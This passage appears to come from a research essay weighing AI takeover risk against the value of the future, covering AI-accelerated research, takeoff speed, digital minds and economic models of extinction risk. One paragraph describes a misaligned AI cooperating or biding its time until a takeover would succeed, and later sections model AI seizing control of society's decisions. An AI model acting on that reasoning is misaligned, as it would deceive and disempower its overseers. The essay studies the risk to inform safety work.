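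In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that the acceleration may not have come from a feedback loop. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit later. This is partly consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

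There is separate evidence that AI makes researchers more productive. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Writing code is only part of research, so total output must have risen by less. But if the new code is as good as the old, every economic model Kwa tried implies coding agents more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. Doubling each researcher's output also may not double the speed of progress, because experiments still take time and computing power.

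By contrast, Google said in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that its AI research had not accelerated significantly from end to end, and that people remained involved even as AI automated some components.

By late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, here meaning AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark need not contradict the October report. AI could contribute a great deal to progress without speeding it up if progress would otherwise have slowed, and things may also have changed in the weeks between. But a general remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a published assessment.

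Even if AI did cause most of Anthropic's acceleration, progress might not keep getting faster. Davidson thinks METR's findings make it much more likely that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. Because research sped up about twofold without running short of compute, Davidson rules out the strongest claims that compute would hold it back, but a shortage could still appear later. At the other extreme, Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

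None of these studies measures how much further software can improve. Anthropic's progress could have doubled in speed whether the remaining room for improvement is a thousandfold or a billionfold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights METR's finding of no strong diminishing returns so far, but this suggests only that the limit is not very close. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress that might have been more informative, but Anthropic redacted them, saying they could help other developers move faster.

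Faster progress could even weaken the case for a large adjustment. Someone who concludes from METR's findings that takeoff will be fast in nearly every world should raise their estimate of the risk in those worlds. This raises the average risk, which lowers the limit on the adjustment factor. To support the common-cause argument, the evidence would have to show that takeoff is much faster when the ceiling is high than when it is low.

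### Less time to respond

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological and political changes of the past century compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. If technology alone had sped up, people would in effect have been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

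The example assumes that human decisions stay slow. AI advisers could speed up some of them, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the pace of human thought and institutional schedules to remain a constraint. They claim that fast progress would bring problems of its own, not that it would be worse overall than slow progress.

Losing time increases the risk of takeover only if people could have used that time to reduce the risk. If AI systems are easy to align, a fast takeoff need not lead to a takeover. If nobody could align them even with decades of work, a slower takeoff would help only if people used the time to stop developing them. Speed matters most between these extremes, where alignment is difficult but achievable and a few more years of research could decide the outcome.

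The argument is about the much more capable systems that could follow early acceleration before anyone has learned to control them. Early acceleration is not very dangerous in itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, even though METR thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

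Capability also affects whether a misaligned AI would try to take over. Even an AI with hostile goals has reason to cooperate or wait as long as an attempt would probably fail, but that reason weakens as its chance of success rises. Once success is almost certain, more capability barely improves its odds. So raising the limit on AI capability from too low for a takeover to high enough for an easy one could increase the risk enormously, while a further millionfold increase might add almost nothing.

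### Help from AI with alignment and defence

More capable AI could also make people safer. *AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) analyses the risk in terms of a "safety tax", meaning how much people have to invest in safety to stay safe as a technology develops. Progress in most technologies does little to help people make that investment. Better solar panels, for example, do not help anyone negotiate a treaty. But AI could do safety research, and it could help rival companies and governments agree to limit dangerous work.

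If AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, a short takeoff could contain as much safety work as a long one. For example, if both go twelve times as fast, a year of work on each takes a month, and safety is no further behind than it would have been. But tasks that depend on people, such as checking results or passing laws, would still take as long as before. The danger therefore comes from whatever AI cannot speed up, and from any lead capabilities research gains over safety research.

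Cotton-Barratt thinks capabilities research may well gain such a lead for a time. Gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety, and work is easier to automate when its results are easy to measure. Safety research may also need philosophical judgement to recognise which directions are safer. Cotton-Barratt expects very advanced systems to have enough of this judgement. Will Aldred, a reader, put the chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at only 30 or 40%, even if it was trying to do what its developers wanted. Cotton-Barratt replied that making AI safe needs only the weaker ability to reason well about questions that have factual answers but are hard to test.

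Cotton-Barratt expects the risk to peak while AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. AI systems around human level would struggle to gain power of their own, since the companies running them would be watching for it and would have far more physical power. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, people and earlier AI systems would probably have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment, and making AI safe would take fewer resources.

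If Cotton-Barratt is right, the risk may not rise steadily with the ceiling. A very low ceiling would keep AI out of the dangerous range. A somewhat higher one could leave it in that range indefinitely, capable enough to threaten humanity but less able to help with safety. That might give people longer to solve the problem by themselves, or just allow more years for something to go wrong. With a very high ceiling, AI could pass through the dangerous range quickly and then help protect against later threats, provided humanity was still in control. The risk might therefore be highest at a middling ceiling, and the overall correlation between ceiling and risk could be weak even if the ceiling strongly affected both capability and speed.

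## Why highly efficient AI could make the future more valuable

A high algorithmic ceiling may make AI more dangerous, but this adds to the value of safety work only if the ceiling also makes futures in which humanity survives more valuable. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Trammell expect that it would, because each unit of computation could produce more value.

The difference in value need not be enormous to matter. In the two-world example, the adjustment factor is 1.24 if the high-capability future is worth twice as much as the low-capability one, 1.58 if it is worth ten times as much, and never more than 1.71, however large the difference. So whether a higher ceiling reliably raises value matters much more than whether it raises value by a factor of ten or a million.

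### From better software to better futures

If a future civilisation runs conscious minds on computers, its population depends partly on how much computation each mind needs. Bostrom estimated that an average star could power about 10²⁵ human lives at a time. Christian Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that this estimate is conservative, because it assumes a computer must carry out all the computation in a human brain. It might be enough to simulate the cerebral cortex in detail and everything else roughly, or to design minds that work differently from human brains. If better software could run an equally good life on a hundredth of the computation, the same star could support 10²⁷ lives. Bostrom also assumed that each digital person would have only the wellbeing of an average healthy human today, but a civilisation with spare computation might use it to make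 experiences richer instead of supporting more people.

But the argument about takeover concerns the most capability that a given amount of computation can produce, while the argument about value concerns the most wellbeing it can produce. A program that needs little computation to design a weapon may feel nothing at all, and it might even be efficient because it leaves out whatever gives rise to experience. The two limits are probably related, since both are higher if brains waste a lot of computation, but nobody knows how closely.

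More capable AI could also help people use energy and matter better. According to *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), a civilisation spread across the solar system would have over two billion times as much solar power as humanity has now. The Milky Way probably has more than 250 million rocky planets at a habitable distance from their stars. Yet a society with less efficient AI could probably invent the same solar collectors and spacecraft, only later. On Bostrom's figures, even a delay of millions of years would lose less value than one extra percentage point of existential risk. Better technology therefore makes high-ceiling worlds much more valuable only if low-ceiling worlds would never develop it.

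### How many lives the future could hold

Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry, who multiplied a conservative estimate of how many people could live in each century by a best guess at how many centuries civilisation would last.

| Extent of civilisation | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
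| Solar system | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

The smallest figure assumes ten billion lives a century for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts. The two Milky Way figures assume ten trillion years, about how long stars will keep shining.

Including digital minds multiplies the estimated number of future lives by ten thousand on Earth and by a billion across the Milky Way. Digital minds could live in a wider range of environments than biological people and turn energy into conscious life more efficiently. They would also survive long voyages more easily, which makes space settlement more likely.

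Spreading from Earth to the Milky Way multiplies the number of biological lives by 10²², an even larger increase than digital minds provide. If high-ceiling and low-ceiling worlds are equally likely to settle the galaxy, both kinds of future grow in the same proportion and the adjustment factor stays the same. Space settlement gives high-ceiling worlds more weight only if they are more likely to achieve it.

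### Why the largest futures dominate the total

Almost all the expected future lives come from a few high-technology scenarios. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that even a 0.01% chance of biological people filling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total. Assuming a 50% chance of no future at all only halves the total.

Even among the large futures, those with digital minds account for most of the expected lives. Suppose someone is almost certain that biological people will settle the Milky Way, and sees only a one in a million chance that digital minds will fill it instead. The digital scenario still contributes 10³⁹ expected lives, or 99.9% of the total, compared with 10³⁶ for the biological one.

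When so few worlds contain nearly all the value, the adjustment factor for a programme that cuts risk proportionally is the risk in those worlds divided by the average risk. If the average risk is 20%, the factor is about 1.5 when the risk in the worlds with the largest futures is 30%, and about 0.5 when it is 10%.

We have some reason to expect above-average risk in those worlds. If AI progress stalled for good at a modest level, the chance of a takeover would be low, and people might never learn to create digital minds. Such worlds would be safer and less valuable than average. But this reason depends more on whether advanced AI is possible than on how efficient it can become. Among worlds that get advanced AI, the link between risk and value could be much weaker.

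### Whether digital minds would have welfare

Nearly all the value in the largest scenarios disappears if digital minds cannot be conscious or cannot have lives that go well or badly for them. Greaves and MacAskill think leading theories in the philosophy of mind support digital consciousness. They also argue that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that it will never exist, since there is no known scientific obstacle.

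Someone who puts the chance at 10% could count each digital life as a tenth of a life, which still leaves 10⁴⁴ lives in the largest scenario. Tarsney notes that people may be reluctant to do this if their doubt seems to be moral rather than factual. A person can be unsure whether a simulated mind feels anything, which is a factual question, and also whether its feelings would matter as much as a person's, which is a moral one.

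If digital minds don't count, the future could still be vast, as the biological figures show, but the algorithmic ceiling would affect its value much less. Software efficiency has little effect on how many people a planet can feed. AI could improve those people's lives through medicine or better government, though probably not by a factor of thousands.

### Views on which value levels off

These figures also assume that twice as many good lives are twice as good. MacAskill challenged this assumption in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion. He described a "Common-sense Eutopia" in which a very large population leads excellent lives and people can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They have complete scientific understanding, war is over, and Earth is a natural paradise. But they never leave the solar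 system, and their civilisation ends when the Sun dies in about five billion years.

There are about 10²² stars that humanity could affect, so a civilisation that settled all of them could be more than 10²² times as large as a Common-sense Eutopia. If value is proportional to size, a one in 10²² chance of an ideal society across all the stars, with extinction soon otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed Common-sense Eutopia. MacAskill considers this the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism. He finds it problematic even to prefer a 10% chance of a Eutopia 20 times the size, with a 90% chance of extinction, to the guaranteed one.

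Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker, replied that it would be strange if adding people were wonderful up to 10¹² and worthless after that. MacAskill accepted that views on which additional people have diminishing value also have serious problems, and said he had no positive view he was excited about.

A year later MacAskill proposed one, developed with Tarsney, in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). On this view, similar experiences add less and less value as their number grows, and the total from any one kind has an upper limit. Value stays roughly proportional to numbers until there are a great many near-duplicates. MacAskill was partly responding to the prospect of a digital monoculture. If value is simply total wellbeing, the best use of a computer is to run copies of whichever mind has the most wellbeing per unit of resources, for as long as possible. He thinks a world with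 many different kinds of excellent life would be better.

Copying the most efficient mind is also the most direct way for a high ceiling to make the future more valuable. If extra copies eventually add almost nothing, a high ceiling has to help in some other way, perhaps by making new kinds of mind possible, which could still matter a great deal. In a second post titled *The Saturation View*, MacAskill replied to readers that even a joyful and varied future could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were modelled on human ones.

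The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from identical excellent lives to varied ones makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answered that variety is valuable as a feature of the whole world, as many people think art or nature is. He also compared the world to a single life, in which most people would choose a variety of wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one. Readers who don't share that preference have little reason to give up proportional value on these grounds, though they still face the gamble for the stars.

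A bounded value function can reduce the adjustment factor. Suppose a future that previously scored x is now worth x/(x + 1), which rises quickly at first but never reaches 1. The low-capability future's value falls from 1 to 0.5, and the high-capability future's value falls from 10 to 0.91. The adjustment factor then falls from 1.58 to 1.21.

The result depends on how close both worlds are to the limit. If they had scored 100 and 1,000, their futures would be worth 0.990 and 0.999, and the factor would be 1.003. If they had scored 0.01 and 0.1, value would still be almost proportional to score, and the factor would be 1.57. Anyone who thinks Common-sense Eutopia is already nearly as good as a future can be should expect a factor near 1. Preventing a takeover would still be enormously valuable, but about equally so in both worlds.

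Many people will be unsure which kind of view is right. Tarsney points out that if they maximise expected value across moral theories as well as outcomes, theories with proportional value tend to dominate, because far more is at stake if those theories are true. The adjustment factor would then stay close to its original size. But philosophers disagree about whether to handle moral uncertainty this way, and the result also depends on how one compares units of value across theories.

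### The charge of relying on tiny probabilities

Some people accept that value is proportional to numbers but still distrust a calculation that bases today's decisions on very unlikely futures. Tarsney examines how far the case for reducing existential risk depends on such futures. He compares spending $1 million on public health programmes, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on existential risk research, which would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. He gets this deliberately low figure by supposing that all human labour over a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, then working out how much of that labour $1 million would buy.

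The benefit of survival lasts until a later event cancels it. Another catastrophe could destroy the civilisation, or a new civilisation could have arisen anyway if humanity had died out. Tarsney writes r for the expected number of such events each year. In his cubic growth model, people start settling space in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. The expected benefit is

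p × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × number of stars reached) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, t is time, and e^(−rt) is the probability that no cancelling event has happened by time t. In the steady state model, people stay on Earth and the term for the stars disappears. The table converts some of Tarsney's results into years of healthy life, to compare them with the 10,000 from public health.

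| Cancelling events per year (r) | Cubic growth model | Steady state model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.4 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33,000 | 1.2 |
| 1 in a million | 470 billion | 120 |
| 1 in 100 million | over 4 quadrillion | 11,900 |

If people settle space, existential risk research does more good than public health as long as r is below about 1 in 7,400. If they stay on Earth, r must be below about 1 in 80 million. Starting settlement 500 years later barely changes the 1 in 7,400 threshold, which supports the view that developing spacecraft early adds little value.

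These results assume that an average star supports only 300 million people. If it instead supported Bostrom's 10²⁵ digital lives, each star would be more than 15 orders of magnitude more valuable. Tarsney calculates that, with r otherwise at 1 in 1,000, even a one in a billion chance of settlement on that scale makes the research at least 1,100 times as good as public health. One anonymous reviewer thought the chance that people would build such a civilisation might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks that estimate is overconfident but admits that the matter requires judgement.

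He concludes that the case for the long-term future survives if one simply maximises expected value, but he is uneasy because its advantage over public health could depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Under more favourable assumptions about settlement and about what $1 million can achieve, people might have to ignore probabilities as large as 10⁻⁸ before public health looked better.

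Greaves and MacAskill reply that the case for AI safety doesn't depend on the largest futures. By their estimates, AI safety work does far more good than malaria nets even with only 10¹⁴ future lives, a figure that excludes digital minds and space settlement. This is a good defense of AI safety as a whole, but it gives less support to the claim that high-ceiling worlds deserve extra weight, because most of those worlds' advantage comes from digital minds.

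A better defence of that claim is that high-ceiling worlds need not be improbable. In the two-world example they have a probability of one half. Someone who ignored every possibility less likely than one in a thousand would still count them, and the adjustment factor would still be 1.58. But they would leave out the far larger futures that might follow from very unlikely combinations of physics and technology. If those futures counted, they could contain most of the expected value, and the factor would depend on how risky AI is in worlds that hardly anyone has thought about.

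### When expected value is undefined

In *The unexpected value of the future*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that if value has no upper limit, the expected value of the future may not exist. He begins with the Pasadena game, a puzzle from decision theory whose prizes alternate between gains and losses. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, these terms sum to about 0.69. But reordering them can produce any total, so the game has no expected value.

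Wilkinson then describes a future that behaves similarly. Civilisation spreads across space in clusters so far apart that no disaster in one can reach the others. Each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one in a given period as to die out. The chance of a very large civilisation then falls so slowly with size that the expected number of lives grows without limit. Those lives might be good or bad on average. The good possibilities add up to positive infinity and the bad ones to negative infinity, so their sum is undefined.

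Anyone who gives this model a probability above zero has the same problem. Expected value theory then cannot rank any option above any other, not even saving a child's life above doing nothing. They can't calculate an adjustment factor either, because it is a ratio of two expected values.

One solution is to give less weight to extreme outcomes, so that a future a million times larger counts for much less than a million times as much. This is mathematically similar to letting value level off. If the weighting also applies to more ordinary differences in value, it shrinks the adjustment factor too. A strict upper limit on value removes the problem entirely, because a bounded quantity always has an average. According to Forethought's summary of *The Saturation View*, a related advantage is that no gamble with a tiny probability can have an arbitrarily high expected value.

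Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value theory without giving up proportional value. His method trims an equal share of probability from the best and worst outcomes, averages the rest, and finds the limit as the trimmed share shrinks to nothing. A version that applies to the difference between two options gives sensible answers in all his test cases. Critics can object that it violates independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which is better. Wilkinson finds this tolerable because any rival that satisfies independence must violate some other plausible condition.

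The method also implies that, if the vast future is more likely to be good than bad, even the slightest increase in its probability outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now. A safety programme's value would then depend almost entirely on how much it raised the chance of such a future. A high ceiling would strengthen the case for the programme only if it made these endlessly growing civilisations more likely. Wilkinson's model gives no particular reason to expect that, since the growth comes from founding new settlements and not from efficient software.

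### The value of a future run by AI

Highly efficient AI could raise the value of a future run by AI after a takeover, as well as one run by humans. Greaves and MacAskill observe that an AI might settle the stars to gather resources for its own goals and create an enormous workforce of other AIs to help. If digital minds can have welfare, the wellbeing of those workers also counts towards the value of that future.

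In Tremlett's symposium, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, thought that AI successors would probably not matter morally. David Manheim thought the most likely default was a takeover by AI without sentience, partly because nobody knows how to create sentience. If they are right, a takeover would leave almost nothing of value, however high the ceiling on the future's value. People who kept control might still learn to create conscious digital minds later. In that case, a higher ceiling would raise the stakes of avoiding a takeover by the full amount of the increase.

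Suppose instead that a future run by people would achieve 10% of the value its world allows, and one run by misaligned AI would achieve 2%. In a low-ceiling world that allows at most 100 units of value, preventing an AI takeover gains 8 units. In a high-ceiling world that allows 1,000, preventing a takeover gains 80. For the gain to stay at 8, the AI would have to achieve 9.2% of the possible value in the high-ceiling world, almost as much as the 10% people would achieve.

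Greater efficiency might raise the stakes much less if people and AI would use it differently. Human societies might be content with something like Common-sense Eutopia and never create vast numbers of digital minds, even if they took few resources to run. An AI that wanted as large a workforce as possible would create them. If their lives were good, most of the benefit of greater efficiency would come after a takeover, and the difference in value between a future without a takeover and one with it could shrink or even reverse. If their lives were miserable, greater efficiency would multiply the suffering, and preventing a takeover would matter even more.

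What those lives would be like may depend partly on decisions people make before any takeover. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill said that the character that developers give AI can affect the value of worlds where it takes over. If developers made even misaligned AI care about the welfare of other minds, a takeover would destroy less value. The reduction in lost value would be largest in high-ceiling worlds, where each unit of computation could support the most welfare, so preventing a takeover would lose some of its extra importance there.

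## Economic models in which AI brings both growth and extinction risk

Economists have built small models in which the same technology makes people richer and might also kill them. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) starts from the common-cause premise. He thinks AI seems most likely to pose an existential risk in the same worlds where it could raise living standards most. He gives no evidence for this link. He uses his models to work out how people should act if AI brings both.

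The more valuable a future with AI would be, the more reason people have to accept some risk of extinction to get it. They also have more reason to pay for safety, because they would lose more if AI killed everyone. Someone who would accept a 30% risk of extinction rather than go without AI might still pay a great deal to cut that risk to 20%.

### How much risk is worth taking for growth

In Jones's simplest model, people choose how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year it runs raises everyone's consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of ending the world. Common estimates for the United States put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or six times an average person's annual consumption. The expected loss from the first year of AI is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so people should run the AI for that year.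 If the risk were 2% a year, the expected loss would be 12%, and they should shut the AI down at once.

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the cost of another year of AI rises. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, which economists write as γ and also call relative risk aversion. Jones uses the standard formula

wellbeing = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

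where c is consumption and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. When γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the second term, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and wellbeing can never exceed ū.

How long people should run the AI depends heavily on the curvature. With a curvature of 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, they should run it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one in three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. Poorer people have more to gain. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption, and would accept a 2% yearly risk that the average American should refuse.

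In a second model, people choose once, rather than every year, whether to adopt AI. If they adopt it, there is some probability that everyone dies immediately, and otherwise they enjoy its benefits from then on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking in each case.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
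|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a curvature of 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1% extinction risk. An average American in this model already has a wellbeing of 6 on a scale that stops at 7, and ordinary growth would close most of that gap even without AI. Total discounted future wellbeing is 325 units without AI, 341.7 with 10% growth, and 350 with infinite consumption.

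### Why longer lives change the answer

AI that cures diseases could justify much more extinction risk than AI that only makes people richer. If it halved mortality, so that people lived for 200 years on average, the future would be worth 458 units, and the tolerable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Extinction also takes away years of life, so the benefit and the danger can be measured in the same terms.

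Caring more about the future can raise or lower the extinction risk people would accept. Jones tried a much lower discount rate in the case of infinite consumption with a curvature of 2. Without longer lives, the tolerable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more that people cared about. With longer lives, it rose from 30% to 91%. The second result depends partly on a fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever once fewer people die. If the same number of people were born each year and lived twice as long, a person who did not discount the future at all would accept a risk of up to 50%.

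Jones acknowledges that, in the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse and would accept less risk. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. In his model, spending removes part of the risk, but each extra dollar removes less than the last. The table gives his main inputs.

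| Input | Main case | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of that part removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The curvature is 2 throughout, and the main case gives no weight to future generations. A life is valued at about $10 million, the figure US agencies use when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

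In the main case, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table, the best level averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations and zero in about 33%.

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar does too little good. To a close approximation, this happens when

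(share removed by one year's GDP × years available) × (expected loss that money could prevent, in years of GDP) < 1

In the main case, the first bracket is 0.5 × 10, or 5. The second is 120 × 0.5 × 1%, or 0.6, because the remaining life at stake is worth about 120 years of consumption when the danger arrives, and spending could remove at most half of a 1% risk. The product is 3, well above the threshold of 1. If spending were a fifth as effective, or the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would fall below 1 and the money would be better spent on something else.

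A larger upside raises the best level of spending in this model because people have more to lose. The best level is 8.3% of GDP if life after AI is worth $5 million per person, and 20.2% if it is worth $15 million.

But the simulations draw the risk and the value of life separately, so they leave out the correlation that Jones described in his earlier paper. With his ranges, even a perfect correlation would raise the average expected loss by only a sixth, because the most valuable lives in the simulations are worth just three times as much as the least valuable. The effect would be larger only if AI could improve the future by far more than that.

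In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest heavily but doubts that governments value extinction risk this way. The United States has spent perhaps $3 billion on defence against asteroids. If that roughly halved the danger, it implies a value of about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of Jones's comparable figure. Countries may also hope to benefit from each other's safety research without paying for it. These are good reasons to expect governments to spend too little, but they do not show that the recommended amount is wrong.

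A more serious weakness is that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. In one scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a regulator wants to keep a lab's risk of catastrophe to about 1% a month without delaying AI by more than a year. The regulator can't do both if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the central estimate, which comes from forecasters' judgments.

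### When people should decline the technology

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model several ways in which AI could lead to extinction. They are concerned with transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. Four probabilities determine the outcome: that such AI arrives (p₁), that it takes control of society's main decisions (p₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), and that an AI with good goals at first cannot correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

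p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

If AI is certain to arrive and take control, and the other two probabilities are 30% each, the total is 51%.

Growiec and Prettner call any such transfer of control a takeover, even if the AI is benevolent. They assume that a transfer is permanent and that a single system ends up in charge, because software is easy to copy and small leads in intelligence grow. An AI in control might ignore human needs altogether, or pursue a measure of welfare that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water. It might also cause slow environmental damage that it has no reason to repair, or stop working after people have come to depend on it.

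In this model, AI control causes both explosive growth and extinction risk. People slow the economy down as long as they make the important decisions, so explosive growth requires them to give up control. This is a strong assumption. Growiec and Prettner accept that powerful AI could speed up growth somewhat with people still in charge, but in their calculations the economy grows 1.75% a year in every future without a takeover. That exaggerates what people would lose by keeping control, and therefore how much risk they should accept.

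Their thresholds depend even more heavily on curvature than Jones's do. Suppose AI would raise growth to 30% a year and people discount the future by 3% a year. A representative person with a curvature of 1 should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45%, while one with a curvature of 2 should decline the technology unless the risk is below about one in 100,000. If the risk keeps rising as people get richer, a person with a curvature of 2 should always decline.

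The figure of one in 100,000 is hard to believe. The published results imply that people start with about 47,000 times the consumption they need to survive. With a curvature of 2, they would already have 99.998% of the maximum possible wellbeing and would value a year of life at about 47,000 years of consumption. Jones puts that value at six years of consumption, based on estimates of what people will pay to avoid danger. Changing the starting level of consumption to match his figure raises the threshold from one in 100,000 to about 8%.

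The results for a curvature of 1 are more plausible, because they imply that a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption. They also imply that people should pay more for safety when AI would bring faster growth. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, a person should give up 71% of consumption every year if AI would bring 5% growth, and 91% if it would bring 40% growth. But with a curvature of 1, wellbeing has no upper limit, and most empirical estimates of curvature are higher.

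### Why a better technology may call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that might turn out to be harmful. The harm could be mass unemployment, disinformation or something worse, but the economy continues afterwards. In their model, a more productive technology does proportionally more damage if misused, and some industries that adopt it cannot switch back.

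Waiting is useful because people learn from it. In the main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster at some point. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, regardless of how many industries have adopted the technology. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years it is about 3%. Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where misuse would do the least harm.

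Faster growth in a new technology can justify adopting it more slowly. If the technology grows by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, but at 3.8%, it should take almost 60 years. One reason is that the damage from a disaster grows along with the technology. Another is that faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of it, much as in Bostrom's argument about settling space.

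The result reverses if the damage is smaller than the benefit, because people would then want to keep using the technology even after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that adopting early neither causes the disaster nor helps anyone learn to prevent it. If people learned to use AI safely by trying it in a few industries, some early adoption could be worthwhile.

This model has no diminishing returns to consumption, since a dollar is worth the same to everyone at all times. A better technology warrants more caution because it makes the possible loss larger. The same would be true of AI if greater efficiency multiplied the suffering after a takeover.

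### What carries over to the long-run future

Jones's thresholds also imply how much better he considers a successful AI future than one without AI. If people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for a successful AI future, it is worth 1/(1 − 0.049), or about 1.05, times as much as a future without AI. Halving mortality raises the ratio to 1.41. With a curvature close to 1, infinite consumption raises it to about 15. If these were the relative values of the high-capability future in the earlier two-world example, the adjustment factors would be 1.02, 1.12 and 1.63 respectively. So if AI's main benefit is to make each person richer, and curvature is 2 or more, the link between risk and value hardly matters.

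A high ceiling could matter much more if AI makes more lives possible. Diminishing returns to consumption apply within a life and do not imply that a second happy person is worth less than the first. For someone who values additional lives, a high ceiling that allowed many more digital minds would be more like longer lives than like higher incomes. Its value would be limited only on a moral view in which extra lives count for less and less. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that consumption, utility and survival leave unspecified much of what would make life good after advanced AI.

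The models mostly count people alive now or their near descendants, so they do not measure the value of a vast future. Discounting gives almost no weight to anyone later. With a discount rate of 3% and a curvature of 2, Growiec and Prettner find it acceptable to develop an AI that is certain to cause extinction, as long as the extinction is at least 379 years away. At that discount rate, everything after year 379 has about one 87,000th of the weight of the whole future.

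Counting future people raises the optimal level of public spending on risk reduction proportionally less than it raises the value at stake. When Jones counts one future generation as large as the present one, the value at stake triples, but optimal spending rises only from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. At that level, spending has already removed 87% of the risk that money can remove, so spending more would achieve little. A single donor gives far too little to reach this limit, so if the future is worth three times as much, the same reduction in risk is worth three times as much to the donor.

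## Why a world that needed saving may be worth less

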